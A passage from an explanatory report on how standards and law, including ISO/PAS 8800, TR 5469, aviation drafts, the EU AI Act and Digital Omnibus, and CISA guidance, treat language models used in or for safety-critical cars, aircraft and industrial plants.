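The gap is even clearer in IEC 61508. A language model that only writes a hazard list might count as class T1, the same class as text editors, because its output contains no code. Yet if the model omits a hazard, the requirement, code and tests for that hazard may also be missing.

### Standards for AI inside the product

The tool rules do not cover a model that runs in the car or plant. Several newer documents do, though most were written for conventional machine learning.

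For cars, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), a type of document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. The specification supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for AI elements in production vehicles, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians. Its general scope also covers a vision-language-action model that steers the car.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, applies to all industries. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions, such as a language model that writes braking code. But TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods without setting requirements.

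Its successor, TS 22440, will have more weight because it is a technical specification. A scope statement published by BSI, the British standards body, adds the use of AI to verify safety functions. Unless otherwise stated, the series applies to all types of AI, which would include generative models, but it gives specific details only on machine learning. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC.

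Aircraft makers have waited longer for a standard on machine learning. Certification normally traces each line of code to a requirement, but a trained network has no lines that can be traced this way. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee on the problem in 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the American aviation authority, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the standard. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026.

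The committee's list of eight documents includes a separate report, due in June 2027, on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. None of the titles mentions generative or continually learning models. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), which the committee has already published, is explicitly not guidance. It classifies AI techniques with an emphasis on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers.

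EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. They cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA's 2024 guidance excluded models that keep learning in operation.

| Document | Status | Generative or continually learning models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024 | Generative models fall within the general scope |
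| TR 5469 | Published January 2024, sets no requirements | Neither is named in the scope |
| TS 22440 | Part 3 in draft, April 2026 | All types of AI, with details only on machine learning |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft, October 2026 | Neither is named in the list of documents |
| EASA specifications | Proposed November 2025 | Built around supervised and unsupervised learning |

These documents offer little help yet to a company that wants a language model in an aircraft control system. A car maker has a published specification, but still has to work out for itself what counts as good evidence about a generative model.

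### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists safety components in critical infrastructure and in products among them. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of training data, document the system, log its operation and make human oversight possible. The system must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. Providers must have a quality management system, monitor the AI system after sale and report serious incidents.

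The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties because the standards that companies need to comply with them were late. It took effect on 27 July 2026. The dates now depend on where the AI works:

| AI safety component in | Which rules apply | From |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
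| Products such as lifts | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery, such as factory robots and forklifts | Machinery Regulation, with AI requirements still to be added | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Rules for those sectors, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No date set in the AI Act |

Emergency braking in a car therefore does not fall directly under the Act's high-risk duties, even if it relies on AI. It must meet vehicle rules such as UN Regulation 152, and lawmakers still have to write the AI requirements into the rules for cars.

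The new definition of a safety component, which matters for plants, covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. An explanatory passage in the regulation excludes systems that serve only assistance, efficiency, automation or convenience. If a language model sets the target level of a water tank to save electricity, its provider can say that it has no safety purpose. But if a wrong target could flood a building, the model might still qualify because its failure would endanger people or property. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* lists further provisions that narrow the definition from August 2028, so providers of systems near the boundary may find it easier to avoid the duties.

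### The dispute over machinery

Disagreement over the rules for industrial products nearly stopped the AI Omnibus. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) reports that the European Parliament wanted to exempt machinery, toys, medical devices and other regulated products from the AI Act, arguing that they already had strict rules and that a second set would only add costs. The final deal granted the exemption only to machinery.

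Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves workers without AI-specific protection for two years. Its example is a forklift whose AI-based emergency braking fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. Without a record of what the system detected, nobody can tell whether the sensors or the AI failed. Manufacturers' use of AI Act standards in the meantime cannot replace a legal duty either.

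The move explains little of the gap. The Omnibus postponed the duties for lifts and other products to the same day, 2 August 2028, so the duties for forklifts would have been delayed even under the AI Act. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) adds that the general safety requirements for machines continue to apply, and that the Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, addresses software and autonomous systems. The greater risk is that the European Commission adds the AI requirements late or weakens them. The law requires protection "consistent with" the AI Act, but nobody can judge whether the requirements provide it until they are written.

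### Updates, learning systems and tools

If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it may keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the high-risk duties, until it significantly changes the design. A lift with an AI safety component that goes on sale in July 2028 could stay exempt for years. It will often be hard to say whether replacing the language model inside a product is a significant change, but there is good reason to treat it as one because an update can change how the product behaves.

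The Act covers generative and continually learning systems. The Omnibus introduced separate codes for assessment bodies that want to examine generative AI, agentic AI, or systems that learn from their environment. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and changes within that description don't require a new assessment. A provider can do this for a controller that adjusts a few settings within known limits, but it is much harder to describe in advance how a language model will change after further training.

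A language model that a developer uses to write braking code is not a component of the car, so the AI Act's high-risk duties for safety components don't apply to it. The company must still support its staff's understanding of the AI they use, but since the Omnibus it no longer has to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge. Engineers have to rely on ISO 26262 and the rules for the finished car to ensure the quality of the code.

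### Advice for plant operators

The clearest official position on language models in industrial plants comes from non-binding guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine agencies from seven countries published on 3 December. CISA is the American cybersecurity agency, and operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies warn that AI can invent plausible but false information, and conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

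The agencies accept some uses of AI in plants. Small predictive models already run close to the equipment, for example to spot a pump that is about to fail. The agencies place language models mainly in the business network, where the models can work with data exported from the plant. They recommend exporting this data without giving the AI permanent access to the control network, so an attacker who takes over the language model has no direct path to the equipment.

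Where AI does influence control, CISA and its partners advise owners to:

- limit active control without a human in the loop;
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual operation;
- test the AI away from the running plant first, including with real hardware;
- log its decisions under an identity of its own, so that investigators can tell them from those of people and other machines;
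- require suppliers to disclose AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.

The grid assistant by Mylonas and colleagues fits this advice well because it explains data and waits for approval before running certain tools. A language model that changes a tank's setpoint every few minutes without approval fits less well, even with a conventional controller below it. The agencies warn that problems with active AI can escalate before operators notice them. A safety filter with fixed limits would reduce that danger, and the guidance recommends safe operating bounds, but it also treats human involvement as necessary.

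The agencies expect that operators who rely on AI will lose manual skills and miss whatever the AI misses, so they recommend training with other sources of information, such as separate sensors. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as with AI reviewers, so the agencies also want owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

The guidance reports no experiments and gives no error rate at which its advice would change. The models have improved since December 2025, but a plant owner who wants to depart from the advice would still have to show that a model is reliable enough for safety decisions. The standards don't yet provide an agreed way to do that.

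### What an approval covers

Generative AI already operates in vehicles on public roads, but permission to operate a vehicle does not include approval of its AI model. Waymo's state permits in California cover its driverless taxi service as a whole. They do not certify the vision-language model in the taxis' software, and they would not allow another company to rely on that model.

In the United States, ordinary cars don't need government approval before sale, because manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The Mercedes CLA with NVIDIA's driving software can therefore be on American roads without any authority having first examined its AI model. In Europe, an authority has to approve the type of car, but it assesses the vehicle and its functions against the applicable rules.

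Approvals provide even less information about generated code. If a manufacturer rates its language model TCL1, the standard requires no qualification, so there may be no certificate that mentions the model. The manufacturer must document the rating internally, but buyers and the public won't see it. American law will not require General Motors, for example, to get approval for the AI-generated code in its next driving system before sale.
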